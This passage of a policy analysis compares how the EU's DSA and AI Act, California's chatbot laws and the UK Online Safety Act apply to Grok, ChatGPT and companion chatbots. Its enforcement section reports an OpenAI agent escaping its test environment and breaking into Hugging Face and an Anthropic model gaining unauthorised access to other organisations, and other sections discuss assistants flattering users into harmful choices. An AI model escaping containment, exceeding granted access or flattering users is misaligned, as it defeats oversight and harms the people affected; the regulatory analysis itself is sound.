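Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States started investigations in January, according to Conger and colleagues, and France opened one into Grok deepfakes on X. Vergnolle cites a Le Monde report from March that French prosecutors suspect Musk of encouraging the controversy to increase X's value. She also cites lawsuits against xAI, including accusations that it trained Grok on child sexual abuse material and failed to adopt "industry-standard guardrails". These cases rest on criminal law and private claims for harm, so they do not depend on how the DSA classifies Grok.

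### A public reply and a private one

Suppose a man asks Grok to undress a colleague in a photo. If he asks Grok's account on X, the result appears in public. If he asks in the Grok app, only he sees it. The image is the same, but most of the DSA's duties apply only on X:

| Rule | Image that Grok's account posts on X | Same image in the Grok app |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk assessment and mitigation | Applies, because X is designated | Does not apply to the app itself |
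| Assessment before launching a critical feature | Applies to Grok's features on X | Does not apply to the app itself |
| Reports of illegal material from the public | Anyone can report the post | Applies if the app is a host, but nobody else sees the image |
| Complaints, priority reports and protection of minors | Apply, because X is a platform | Do not apply to private replies |
| Data access for researchers | Applies | Does not apply to the app itself |
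| AI Act ban on "nudification" | Applies | Applies |

The ban in the last row took effect on 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. It covers AI systems whose purpose is to create sexual images of people without their consent, and systems that companies place on the market without reasonable safety measures to prevent such images, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). A general assistant such as Grok can fall under the second part, whether or not it publishes the images. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the AI Act has also required labels on deepfakes since August, but a label does little to help a woman shown in a sexual deepfake.

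The Council and the Parliament added the ban to the Commission's November 2025 proposal after the Grok images appeared. Vergnolle questions whether new rules were better than vigorous enforcement of existing ones, but the private app is a good reason to have both. The ban may miss some images that the DSA covers. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that altering a picture does not count as manipulation if it leaves the person's intimate parts no more exposed than before. Replacing a dress with a swimsuit might therefore be lawful under the ban. X would still have to consider thousands of such images in its risk assessment, because the DSA covers lawful material that contributes to gender-based violence.

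The man could also save the image from the app and post it on X himself. X would then have a platform's duties for his post, just as it would if the image came from another company's software. Vergnolle goes further and argues that each of the three variants of Grok is either part of X or a "related system". For the app, this is most convincing where the same model and filters also serve X, because a weakness in them can produce harmful images in both places. But if X can meet its duties by blocking its own account and removing uploaded images, the DSA gives the Commission little basis for ordering changes to the app. Bellissens (2026) writes in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* that X and Grok are both subject to the DSA, but for Grok this is clear only for its features on X.

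X also offers a private Grok chat inside its app. The chat is probably more like AI Mode, Google's conversational search, than a private messaging service, because X itself supplies the replies as a feature of a designated service. Because nobody publishes anything in the chat, X could still compare it with Snapchat's private messages, which Snapchat's designation does not cover.

Liability for the public post depends on who supplied it. The user asked for the image, but Grok generated it and posted it from its own account. If X and xAI are one provider, as the Commission's decision implies, the image comes at least partly from the provider itself, which would make it hard for X to claim the DSA's liability exemption. If the court treats the companies as separate, X could argue that xAI is just another user of its platform. X would still have to assess the risk, because that duty covers illegal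 material on its service whoever created it.

### If ChatGPT had been part of a social network

The Commission source told Stieffatre that the conclusion on ChatGPT would have been different if it had been part of a social network. The Grok case partly supports this, because the Commission could investigate Grok's features on X without designating Grok separately.

The law did not require that result, though. One company can have several designations, so the Commission could have treated ChatGPT as a search engine even in that case, if enough people used its search. The network's designation would have made this less urgent.

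It would also have brought more duties, including the platform rules on manipulative interfaces and the use of sensitive data in advertising. But if OpenAI had kept a separate app, as xAI has, the network's label would not have covered that app. ChatGPT's app has enough search users in the EU to qualify by itself, but Grok's probably does not. Vergnolle cites an estimate of 83.5 million monthly users in late 2025, apparently worldwide, and more than half would have to be in the EU to reach the 45 million threshold.

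An assistant's duties also depend on the kind of network it is built into. WhatsApp, for example, was designated only because of its public Channels, whereas Meta's assistant answers people in private WhatsApp chats. A version of ChatGPT built into such an app might have had fewer duties than it has now, while one that posted its replies on X would have had more.

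## The AI Act's rules for the model behind the assistant

Grok's own app probably has too few users in the EU to enter the DSA's top tier, but its developer, xAI, still has duties under EU law for the model that runs it. These duties come from the AI Act's chapter on "general-purpose" models, which can do many different tasks and which companies can build into many products. The models behind ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok all qualify. The duties are tied to the model, so it makes little difference whether people use it through a search engine, a social network or a private app.

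### A threshold measured in computing power

Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangers and keep them secure. The European Commission explains that systemic risks, under the AI Act, are "risks of large-scale harm" from the most advanced models, or from others with an equivalent impact.

Article 51, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, puts a model in the upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. A model also qualifies if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication).

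A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would reach the threshold of 10²⁵ operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of such a training run at tens of millions of euros. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue that its model is an exception.

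One advantage of a threshold based on computing power is that a developer knows how much computing it has used before anyone outside the company has tried the model, whereas a service enters the DSA's top tier only after 45 million people in the EU have started using it. But computing power is a rough guide to ability. Developers have learned to get more out of the same amount of training, so a model below the threshold can outperform an older one above it. The Commission can respond by designating a model individually or changing the threshold.

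User numbers have some bearing on how the Act treats a model. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* includes a recital under which a model can pose systemic risks because of its reach in the EU market. An annex to the Act lists registered users among the factors the Commission may weigh. A model is presumed to have a high market impact once its developer has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. These figures cover users of the model in all its products, so they can't replace the DSA's count of one service's users.

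OpenAI must meet the duties for the models inside ChatGPT even if it never sells them separately, because under Recital 97 a developer places a model on the market when it puts the model into its own product. A company that builds an assistant on somebody else's model generally does not take on that developer's duties. DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) describes the guidelines the Commission adopted in July 2025, under which a company that modifies a model becomes a developer if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. Few makers of assistants would come close to that threshold.

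### What developers must document, test and report

Article 53 sets four duties for developers of general-purpose models. They must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. They must also give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Developers of openly licensed models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

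The training summary is the only one of the four that the public is certain to see. It names the main collections of data and describes the rest in general terms. A newspaper could learn from it that a developer used a large archive of web pages, but probably not whether the archive contained a particular article. The AI Office checks that a summary and a copyright policy exist, but does not check them against individual works.

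Article 55 adds four more duties for models with systemic risk. The developer must:

- evaluate the model, which includes adversarial testing, where testers deliberately try to make it behave dangerously;
- assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from developing, releasing or using it;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office;
- protect the model and the computers that hold it against theft and attack.

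All of these duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though for models already on the market by then, developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The amendments known as the Digital Omnibus (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) came into force on 27 July 2026 and did not change those dates. They postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. A general assistant does not normally count as high-risk, but a version sold to recruiters for ranking candidates would.

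### The safety chapter of the code of practice

Article 55 states its duties in a few lines and doesn't explain how to meet them. The Commission published a voluntary code of practice on 10 July 2025 that does. Independent experts drafted the code, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and it is the most detailed account in EU law of how a company should decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

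A company that signs must first write a safety and security framework, which sets out how it will assess and control risks across all its models. The company gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the framework and reviews the framework at least once a year.

For each model, the company then identifies the risks. It must always examine four:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm:** the model could help someone make or use such a weapon.
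- **Loss of control:** people could become unable to direct, change or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model could make serious attacks on computer systems easier.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model could strategically distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who take high-stakes decisions.

It must also look for other systemic risks, and an appendix gives public mental health as an example.

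The company next estimates how likely and how severe each risk is by testing the model and considering scenarios of how harm could occur. It compares the result with acceptance levels it set in advance, defined mostly by what a model can do. For biological weapons, one level might be that the model helps a beginner no more than a textbook does, and the next that it measurably helps a beginner complete difficult laboratory steps. The company must specify the safeguards for each level and leave a margin for error. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it must not go ahead, and it may have to add safeguards, limit who can use the model, or withdraw it.

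The code's main weakness is that companies write their own levels, so two developers could test equally dangerous models and reach different decisions while both following the code. Still, writing a level down beforehand makes it harder for a company to change its mind about what is acceptable when a launch date is close, and the AI Office can ask why the company chose that level.

The company records its reasoning in a model report, which it normally sends to the AI Office by the time it releases the model. The public sees at most a summary. The full report describes the model, the test results and the safeguards, and explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. The company must update the report if new evidence undermines that explanation.

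Independent outside evaluators must also test the model. A company can skip this if the model is similarly safe to one that has already been through this testing, or if the company has searched properly and found no qualified evaluator. The second exception could matter a good deal, since few organisations can test a model for dangerous biological capabilities. After release, the company must report a death linked to the model within 10 days, and serious harm to someone's physical or mental health within 15 days.

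Only harmful manipulation comes close to the everyday behaviour of an assistant. A campaign that used a model to persuade thousands of people not to vote would fit the definition. A lonely user's growing dependence on ChatGPT over many months probably would not, because the definition concerns strategic influence on populations or powerful people. A developer could examine such dependence as a risk to public mental health, but the code leaves the developer to judge whether the problem is systemic.

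*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories to the code of practice. The company behind Grok signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign. Meta has the same legal duties, but according to Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, developers outside the code must show the Commission other adequate means of compliance. Signing gives a company limited protection, because a recital of the Omnibus states that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity". Official European standards do grant one, but none exist yet for these models.

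### Rules on how an assistant behaves

The AI Act also regulates AI systems, the products that companies build around models, and two of its articles bear directly on conversation.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required providers of systems that interact with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with an AI. Providers must also mark generated text, images, sound and video in a form that software can detect, and those with systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to do so. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the extra time applied only to the marking. A separate code covers these duties, and the European Commission has listed more than 180 signatories.

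A provider need not tell people they are dealing with AI when that is already obvious. Someone who asks ChatGPT about trains to Turin knows it is a machine. The rule is more useful to someone who calls a company's helpline and hears a convincing synthetic voice. Desara Dushi, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the "obviousness" standard is based on the average consumer in EU consumer law and is still vague. Companions are a harder case, because a user may know at the start that a character is software but be less sure after months of affectionate messages.

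Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank Interface makes the more basic objection that AI can persuade people who know they are talking to a chatbot. She is surely right that a notice does not protect someone from bad advice. The article deals with deception about who is speaking, and in the cases of delusion and dependency linked to ChatGPT, nobody seems to have thought it was human.

Article 5 bans some practices outright, including AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour. The technique must impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A second ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Both bans have applied since 2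 February 2025.

If an assistant agrees with a user's wish to stop taking medication, the harm may be serious, and the user might not have stopped otherwise. It is much harder to show that the assistant used a "purposefully manipulative" technique. Developers often train models on people's ratings of replies, and people tend to rate agreeable replies highly, so a developer can produce a flattering assistant without meaning to. Under Recital 29, nobody needs to have intended the harm, but the technique itself must still count as manipulative. An assistant designed to plead with users whenever they tried to leave would be a much clearer breach.

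The new ban on sexual images made without consent avoids this difficulty, because a provider breaks it if such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. If legislators had written the manipulation ban the same way, a regulator could ask whether harmful flattery was foreseeable and what the company had done to prevent it.

### Enforcement since August 2026

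For a year the Commission could not penalise developers who broke the model rules. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, test models, order a developer to reduce risks and have a model withdrawn from the market. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

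A company with €10 billion in turnover could therefore pay up to €300 million for breaking the model rules, half the DSA's maximum. The AI Act's highest fines, for the practices banned in Article 5, go up to 7% of turnover, or €700 million for the same company.

The European Commission says it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with developers and reserves formal powers for cases where these fail, but it began using those powers quickly. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The Chinese business site Huxiu reports more than 30 recipients, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (Huxiu's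 *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026)).

The first real dispute is about security breaches, not conversation. During the summer an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, escaped its test environment and broke into the AI development platform Hugging Face. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of that report, adds that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported that, as of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing their replies and could open formal proceedings before the end of the month.

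Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree over whether the AI Act covers the incidents. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Huxiu calls this a structural gap and notes that an Illinois law names development as a trigger. The Commission can reasonably argue that the Act applies if the agent ran on a model that was already on sale or that OpenAI later released, because Article 55 expressly includes risks from a model's development. Its argument is much weaker for a model that is never released.

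The DSA would not help here because it regulates only services that a company offers to users. Rules for models exist to prevent events like laboratory accidents, so the doubt about whether they apply is a serious flaw.

Staffing also constrains the AI Office. A Commission official told Soares that the office has 145 staff, including 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, and the Commission has asked for 38 more. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for strict enforcement, wants the office to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models.

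### Who supervises which assistant

The AI Office has always been responsible for models, but national authorities were to supervise most AI systems. An assistant's maker would therefore have answered to one body for the model and to others for the product. The Omnibus changed this by giving the AI Office sole responsibility for two groups of systems. Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* dates the change to 2 August 2026.

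The AI Office now supervises any system whose maker, or another company in the same group, also developed the model. It also supervises any system that is, or sits inside, a very large online platform or search engine under the DSA. ChatGPT belongs to both groups, so the AI Office would have supervised it even if the Commission had never designated it. The second group matters more for Bing, where Microsoft has used OpenAI's models:

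| Product | AI Act duties for the model | AI Act rules for the assistant | Top tier of the DSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | AI Office | AI Office | Commission |
| AI Overviews and AI Mode in Google Search | AI Office | AI Office | Commission |
| Generated answers in Bing, where OpenAI's models write them | AI Office, supervising OpenAI | AI Office, because Bing is designated | Commission |
| Claude, the Gemini app and Grok's app | AI Office | AI Office, because the same group makes both | Not designated |
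| Undesignated assistant built on another company's model | AI Office, supervising the model's developer | National authority | Not designated |

The AI Office can inspect the premises of these companies and order them to explain their systems and keep documents. It can also impose daily penalties on those that refuse to cooperate.

Since the AI Office is part of the Commission, one institution now applies both laws to ChatGPT. But under Recital 32 of the European Union's amending regulation, information obtained under one law may be used to enforce the other only if the company agrees. If the AI Office tested OpenAI's latest model and found it unusually good at changing people's political opinions, the officials who judge OpenAI's DSA risk assessment could ask the AI Office for its opinion on the risk, but they would need OpenAI's consent to use the test results. Otherwise they would have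 to request the material again under their own powers.

The restriction protects companies, which might be less open in compliance dialogues if every answer could be used in another case. But it works against the Omnibus's aim of coherent supervision. If both sets of officials penalise the same conduct, they must take each other's fines into account so that the total stays proportionate.

### Recital 118 and the presumption of compliance

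Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, AI models embedded in designated very large online platforms or search engines are already subject to the DSA's system of risk management. The AI Act's "corresponding obligations" should therefore "be presumed to be fulfilled", unless significant systemic risks that the DSA does not cover emerge in those models.

The recital clearly fits companies such as Google and Microsoft, which build models into designated search engines. It now also fits OpenAI, whose main product is the designated service. On a broad reading, OpenAI could carry out a DSA risk assessment of ChatGPT and tell the AI Office that this met its duty to assess the model.

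The strongest objection to that reading is that no article of the AI Act contains the presumption, and a recital cannot override an article. Article 55 has no exception for designated services. The presumption also covers only duties that have a counterpart in the DSA, which has no rules comparable to the AI Act's on documentation, training data or the security of a model's parameters. Finally, it applies only "to the extent" that a model is embedded in a designated service, and OpenAI also sells access to its models to other companies, whose products the assessment of ChatGPT would not examine.

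The exception for risks outside the DSA is harder to apply. The risk that a model escapes its developer's control during testing is clearly outside the DSA. The risk that a model explains to a ChatGPT user how to grow a dangerous virus is a less clear case, because Article 34 of the DSA mentions both public health and public security, so OpenAI could argue that the DSA already covers it. The better view is that the DSA deals with what may happen when ChatGPT gives such answers to its users, while the model rules also cover the model's ability to produce them, which is present in every other product that uses the model.

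Harmful manipulation is covered by both the code and the DSA. If OpenAI's model can persuade voters with false claims, that is one of the code's four risks and also a foreseeable negative effect on elections under the DSA. The presumption might reasonably apply here, and it could reduce scrutiny. The code requires a test against acceptance levels around the time of release, with outside evaluators. The DSA sets no level at which a company must stop, and it may let the company wait until the next yearly assessment to examine a new model. If OpenAI relied on the DSA alone, it could release a more persuasive model in February and assess it the following January.

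There is no basis for a presumption until OpenAI completes its first DSA assessment, due in January 2027.

The later Omnibus is more cautious on this question. Its Recital 32 makes the DSA's risk assessment, mitigation and audit the "first point of entry" for assessing AI systems in designated services, without limiting the AI Office's power to investigate breaches afterwards. This sets the order of assessment but does not deem any duty fulfilled. The recital concerns AI systems and does not mention the duties of model developers, so it leaves Recital 118 unchanged for them.

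The Commission's conduct so far suggests that it reads the presumption narrowly. Google has operated a designated search engine with a built-in model for years, yet it was among the companies that received requests for information in August. The Commission is also preparing a possible case against OpenAI after designating ChatGPT. The OpenAI case is weaker evidence, because the incidents took place outside ChatGPT and the recital would not cover them however it is read.

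### Two risk assessments for one product

Barata told Jahangir that designating ChatGPT would create "clear overlaps between the DSA and the AI Act" on systemic risk. Burges Salmon likewise tells its clients that the designation adds a parallel set of obligations. A company in OpenAI's position might run one set of tests on election questions and write up the results twice, in different formats, for officials who may not share them. The second write-up would probably add little work compared with the tests. Conflicting instructions would be worse, for example if the AI Office wanted a model to refuse more questions about viruses while the DSA's supervisors worried about users' access to health information.

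Helberger argues that applying the DSA would be a gain because it widens the inquiry from risks in the model itself to the ways people use it, such as spreading illegal content, and gives researchers a right to data that the AI Act lacks. The second point is hard to dispute, since the evidence in a model report goes to the AI Office and independent academics have no legal right to check it.

In October 2025, Vermeulen contrasted the DSA's binding duties with the "voluntary AI-safety frameworks" that the industry was used to. The contrast has since weakened, because the Commission can now fine a developer that does not assess its model. But the DSA requires outside auditors to examine risk assessments every year, while the AI Act requires no regular audit of a developer's compliance.

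PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Facing Dual Regulatory Regimes Under New EU Designation* (2026) describes the AI Act as governing the model and the DSA as governing how the service distributes information. This is a good first approximation, but some of an assistant's behaviour depends on both the model and the service. Whether ChatGPT flatters a user, for example, depends on the model's training and on the service's standing instructions, memory and conversation length. A model evaluation might test single replies and miss how the assistant behaves over three months. A DSA assessment could study that longer period, if the Commission holds that the assessment extends beyond search.

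Presuming that one assessment satisfies both laws would make this gap easier to overlook. The Commission could instead let OpenAI submit the same evidence under both laws wherever the questions match, and require it to state in each document what the other does not cover. Recital 32 already allows this if OpenAI consents to the sharing, and a company that complains of duplication would find it hard to justify refusing.

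## Laws written for chatbots

Some laws regulate conversations with chatbots, whichever model produces them and whether or not the assistant searches the web. California did this in October 2025 with Senate Bill 243 (SB 243), a law on "companion chatbots", and added a stricter law for children in September 2026. The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act of 2023 covers only some chatbots, and the government is working out how to include the rest.

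### What California counts as a companion

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", for example by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical help. It also excludes video game characters that can talk only about the game, and voice-controlled speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to stir the user's emotions.

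SB 243 very probably covers ChatGPT, even though OpenAI offers it as a general assistant. According to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, unless an exclusion applies, coverage depends on what a chatbot can do, not on its purpose. ChatGPT can remember earlier conversations, and people confide in it about divorce and loneliness. The law probably covers Claude and the Gemini app too. *Companion chatbots* (2026), by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, describes companion chatbots as tools that "simulate human connection". That phrase suggests Character.AI more than ChatGPT, but the statute's definition is broader.

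Before the governor signed the bill, Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* warned that it might also cover virtual assistants and the chatbots on company websites. The customer service exclusion protects most company chatbots, as long as they are used "only" for customer service. It covers a bank's bot that answers questions about overdrafts. If the bank builds the bot on a general model and lets it chat about a customer's bereavement, the exclusion becomes doubtful.

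New York had enacted a law on AI companions earlier in 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, New York's definition refers to a chatbot's ability to retain a user's history or start conversations unprompted. California's definition does not, so it is slightly broader. An assistant that only responds to users may more easily fall outside New York's law.

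SB 243 applies to anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to a user in California. It has no user threshold like the DSA's 45 million, so a start-up with 200 users has the same duties as OpenAI.

### What SB 243 requires

California requires a company that runs a companion chatbot to make clear that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would think it was, much as Article 50 of the AI Act does in the EU. The company may not let the chatbot talk to users of any age unless it has a protocol to stop the chatbot from producing material about suicide or self-harm. The chatbot must also refer users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm to a crisis service, and the company must publish details of the protocol on its website.

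Three further duties apply if the company knows that the user is a minor. It must tell her that she is talking to an AI, remind her at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling her to engage in sexual conduct. These duties are quite narrow. A minor who talks to the chatbot for two hours every evening may never see a reminder. The duties do not cover romantic role-play in text, and a company that never asks users' ages can often say it did not know that a user was a minor.

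From 1 July 2027 companies must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention on their protocols and on how many crisis referrals they made in the previous calendar year. The office will publish data from the reports. The number of referrals will be hard to interpret, because it could rise if more users were in distress, if detection improved or if the software raised more false alarms. Companies must use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal thoughts, but the Daily Journal's *SB 243 new safety rules for AI companion chatbots* notes that the law gives no guidance on which methods are suitable. Companies do not have to report how often a chatbot replied badly, which would be a better measure of whether the protocol works.

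SB 243 relies on private lawsuits and provides no civil penalties. Someone injured by a violation can seek a court order, legal costs and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. A family could sue if a chatbot encouraged their child to harm herself. A user would probably find it harder to show injury from one missed reminder, or from a protocol missing from a website.

According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier draft also included provisions for regular outside audits and for reasonable steps against giving users rewards at unpredictable times, a technique used in slot machines. A coalition of trade organisations, including TechNet and the CCIA, opposed the bill, and the final text has neither provision.

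### Adam's Law

SB 1119 brought back the audits the following year. It is known as Adam's Law after the teenager Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI. The legislature passed it on 31 August 2026, the day the Commission designated ChatGPT, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September. According to the Assembly committee's analysis of a draft, the bill uses the same definition of a companion chatbot as SB 243.

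The law applies to children's use of chatbots. Its authors list the main requirements in the California Senate's *A Victory for Children*:

- Companies must assess the risks before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, and submit to independent audits whose findings go to the state's attorney general.
- By default, children get no notifications, a time limit and restricted memory between conversations, and only a parent can change these settings.
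- Companies must notify a parent if there is a credible threat of imminent self-harm, or if they know that the child has already engaged in it.
- Companies are liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against certain kinds of output, including romantic role-play, "excessive praise or flattery" and emotional manipulation that isolates a child from friends and family.

The rule on outputs addresses the harm that the EU's laws handle least well. The AI Act's ban on manipulation hardly covers unintended flattery, whereas Adam's Law requires companies to take reasonable measures to prevent it. Adults do not get this protection. If the man whom ChatGPT encouraged to stop his medication had lived in California, only SB 243's general rules on disclosure and suicide would have covered him.

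OpenAI supported the law, which it said "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools", according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026). Large companies have a commercial reason to accept such rules. Kandi Parsons, a lawyer quoted in *Newsom Signs Landmark California Children’s Online Safety Bills Into Law* (2026), says that protections cost money and that companies generally prefer their competitors to face the same requirements.

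### Which chatbots the Online Safety Act covers

British law regulates some chatbots indirectly, through the Online Safety Act. The act covers search services and "user-to-user" services, where people can share content with one another. It also requires services that publish pornography to use highly effective age checks. Ofcom, the regulator, explains in *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) that a chatbot is covered if it meets one of these definitions or forms part of a service that does. A chatbot falls outside the act if it does not let users interact with one another, does not search multiple websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography.

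The British definition of a search service is easier to meet than the DSA's, which refers to searching "all websites". According to Taylor Wessing's *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI*, a service qualifies if it lets users search more than one website or database. A legal research assistant that searches two databases of judgments could therefore be a search service under the Online Safety Act but not under the DSA.

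Providers of covered services must assess the risk that users will come across illegal content, reduce that risk and make such content easy to report. But the act does not cover everything that a web-searching assistant produces. RPC's *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots* quotes Ofcom's view that images and videos a chatbot creates without searching the internet are generally outside the act. In November 2025, an Ofcom official put ChatGPT in a "gray area", according to MLex's *AI chatbots tackled 'case by case' under UK online safety law*.

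The two approaches sort the same products differently:

| Product | California's SB 243 | Online Safety Act in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, answering from a web search | Probably covered | Covered as a search service |
| ChatGPT, answering from the model alone | Probably covered | Generally not covered |
| Companion app whose users publish characters for others | Covered | Covered as a user-to-user service |
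| Companion app with no sharing, search or pornography | Covered | Not covered |
| Shop's customer service bot | Excluded | Not covered if it searches only the shop's own site |

Taylor Wessing also doubts whether the output of a chatbot that the provider controls can be "illegal content" under the act. Content is illegal if it amounts to a criminal offence, and many offences depend on intent. Software has no intentions, so a regulator would have to find the necessary state of mind in the user or the company.

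### Closing the gap in Britain

In January 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into X over sexualised images that Grok's account had posted, but it could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way. Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026) reports that on 16 February the government promised to bring all chatbot providers under the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content. To avoid waiting for a new online safety bill, the government amended the Crime and Policing Bill, already before Parliament, to let ministers change the act through secondary legislation, according to the law firm CMS. The bill had become law by May.

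Ministers had not yet used the power when they opened a seven-week consultation on 8 December. They are consulting on how to close the gap, having already decided to close it. Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the government proposes a new category of AI services for Ofcom to oversee. The culture and digital department's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) says that the consultation also covers image, video and audio generators and tools that act on a user's behalf. It closes on 26 January 2027, and the government plans to put regulations before Parliament later that year, so the law's current scope will remain in place until then.

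The new duties would resemble the DSA's more than California's. Providers would have to assess the risk that their service produces illegal content and choose measures to reduce it. Ofcom could fine them up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The DSA's limit is 6% of revenue.

The plan concerns illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material, fraud and encouragement of suicide. A chatbot that flatters a lonely adult for months or agrees with his delusions usually breaks no criminal law. The government has separate plans for children. In June, *UK under-16s social media rules to reach into gaming and AI chatbots* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that restrictions planned for under-16s would extend to chatbots.

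### The EU's Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would turn the directive on unfair commercial practices into a directly applicable regulation and add nearly twenty specific obligations on "digital fairness", according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). It includes a blacklist of manipulative interface designs and an off switch for addictive features (Stanciuc, *Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). Consumer law applies to any company that deals with consumers, so an assistant would not have to be a platform or a search engine, or have 45 million users, to be covered. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026), Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for EDRi, lists AI agents that act for people among the subjects the proposal covers, and criticises it for leaving too much to users. An off switch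 is indeed a weak remedy for someone who doesn't want to stop. The harder question for assistants is whether rules on design cover what a companion says, such as a plea not to leave, as well as its buttons and notifications. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) finds that parts of the text need clarification and leaves open how well it would protect consumers who use AI agents. Neither the Parliament nor the Council has taken a position, so the proposal could change a good deal before it becomes law.

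### Free expression and age checks

In the United States, the First Amendment limits how legislatures can regulate speech. The notices SB 243 requires are fairly safe, because courts accept a duty to state a plain fact about one's own product more readily than a restriction on what the product may say. Adam's Law is more open to challenge, because a company's liability for "excessive praise" depends on the content of lawful statements. Its defenders can answer that it regulates how companies design a product for children and silences no one. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that it was, at an early stage of a case about a boy who died after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. Parsons expects groups to challenge further AI laws if they are more restrictive.

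The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organisation, urged Newsom to veto a different bill he signed that day, which bars under-16s from social media with "addictive" features. It argued that the definition was so broad that the law would cut young people off from essential information. The chatbot law had wider support but raises a similar worry. A teenager may ask a chatbot about abuse at home because she cannot ask her parents, and if she has harmed herself, the company must now tell them. Legislators evidently thought a parent's chance to intervene was worth more than the child's privacy. That judgment is reasonable when the threat is imminent, but less obviously so when the self-harm is in the past.

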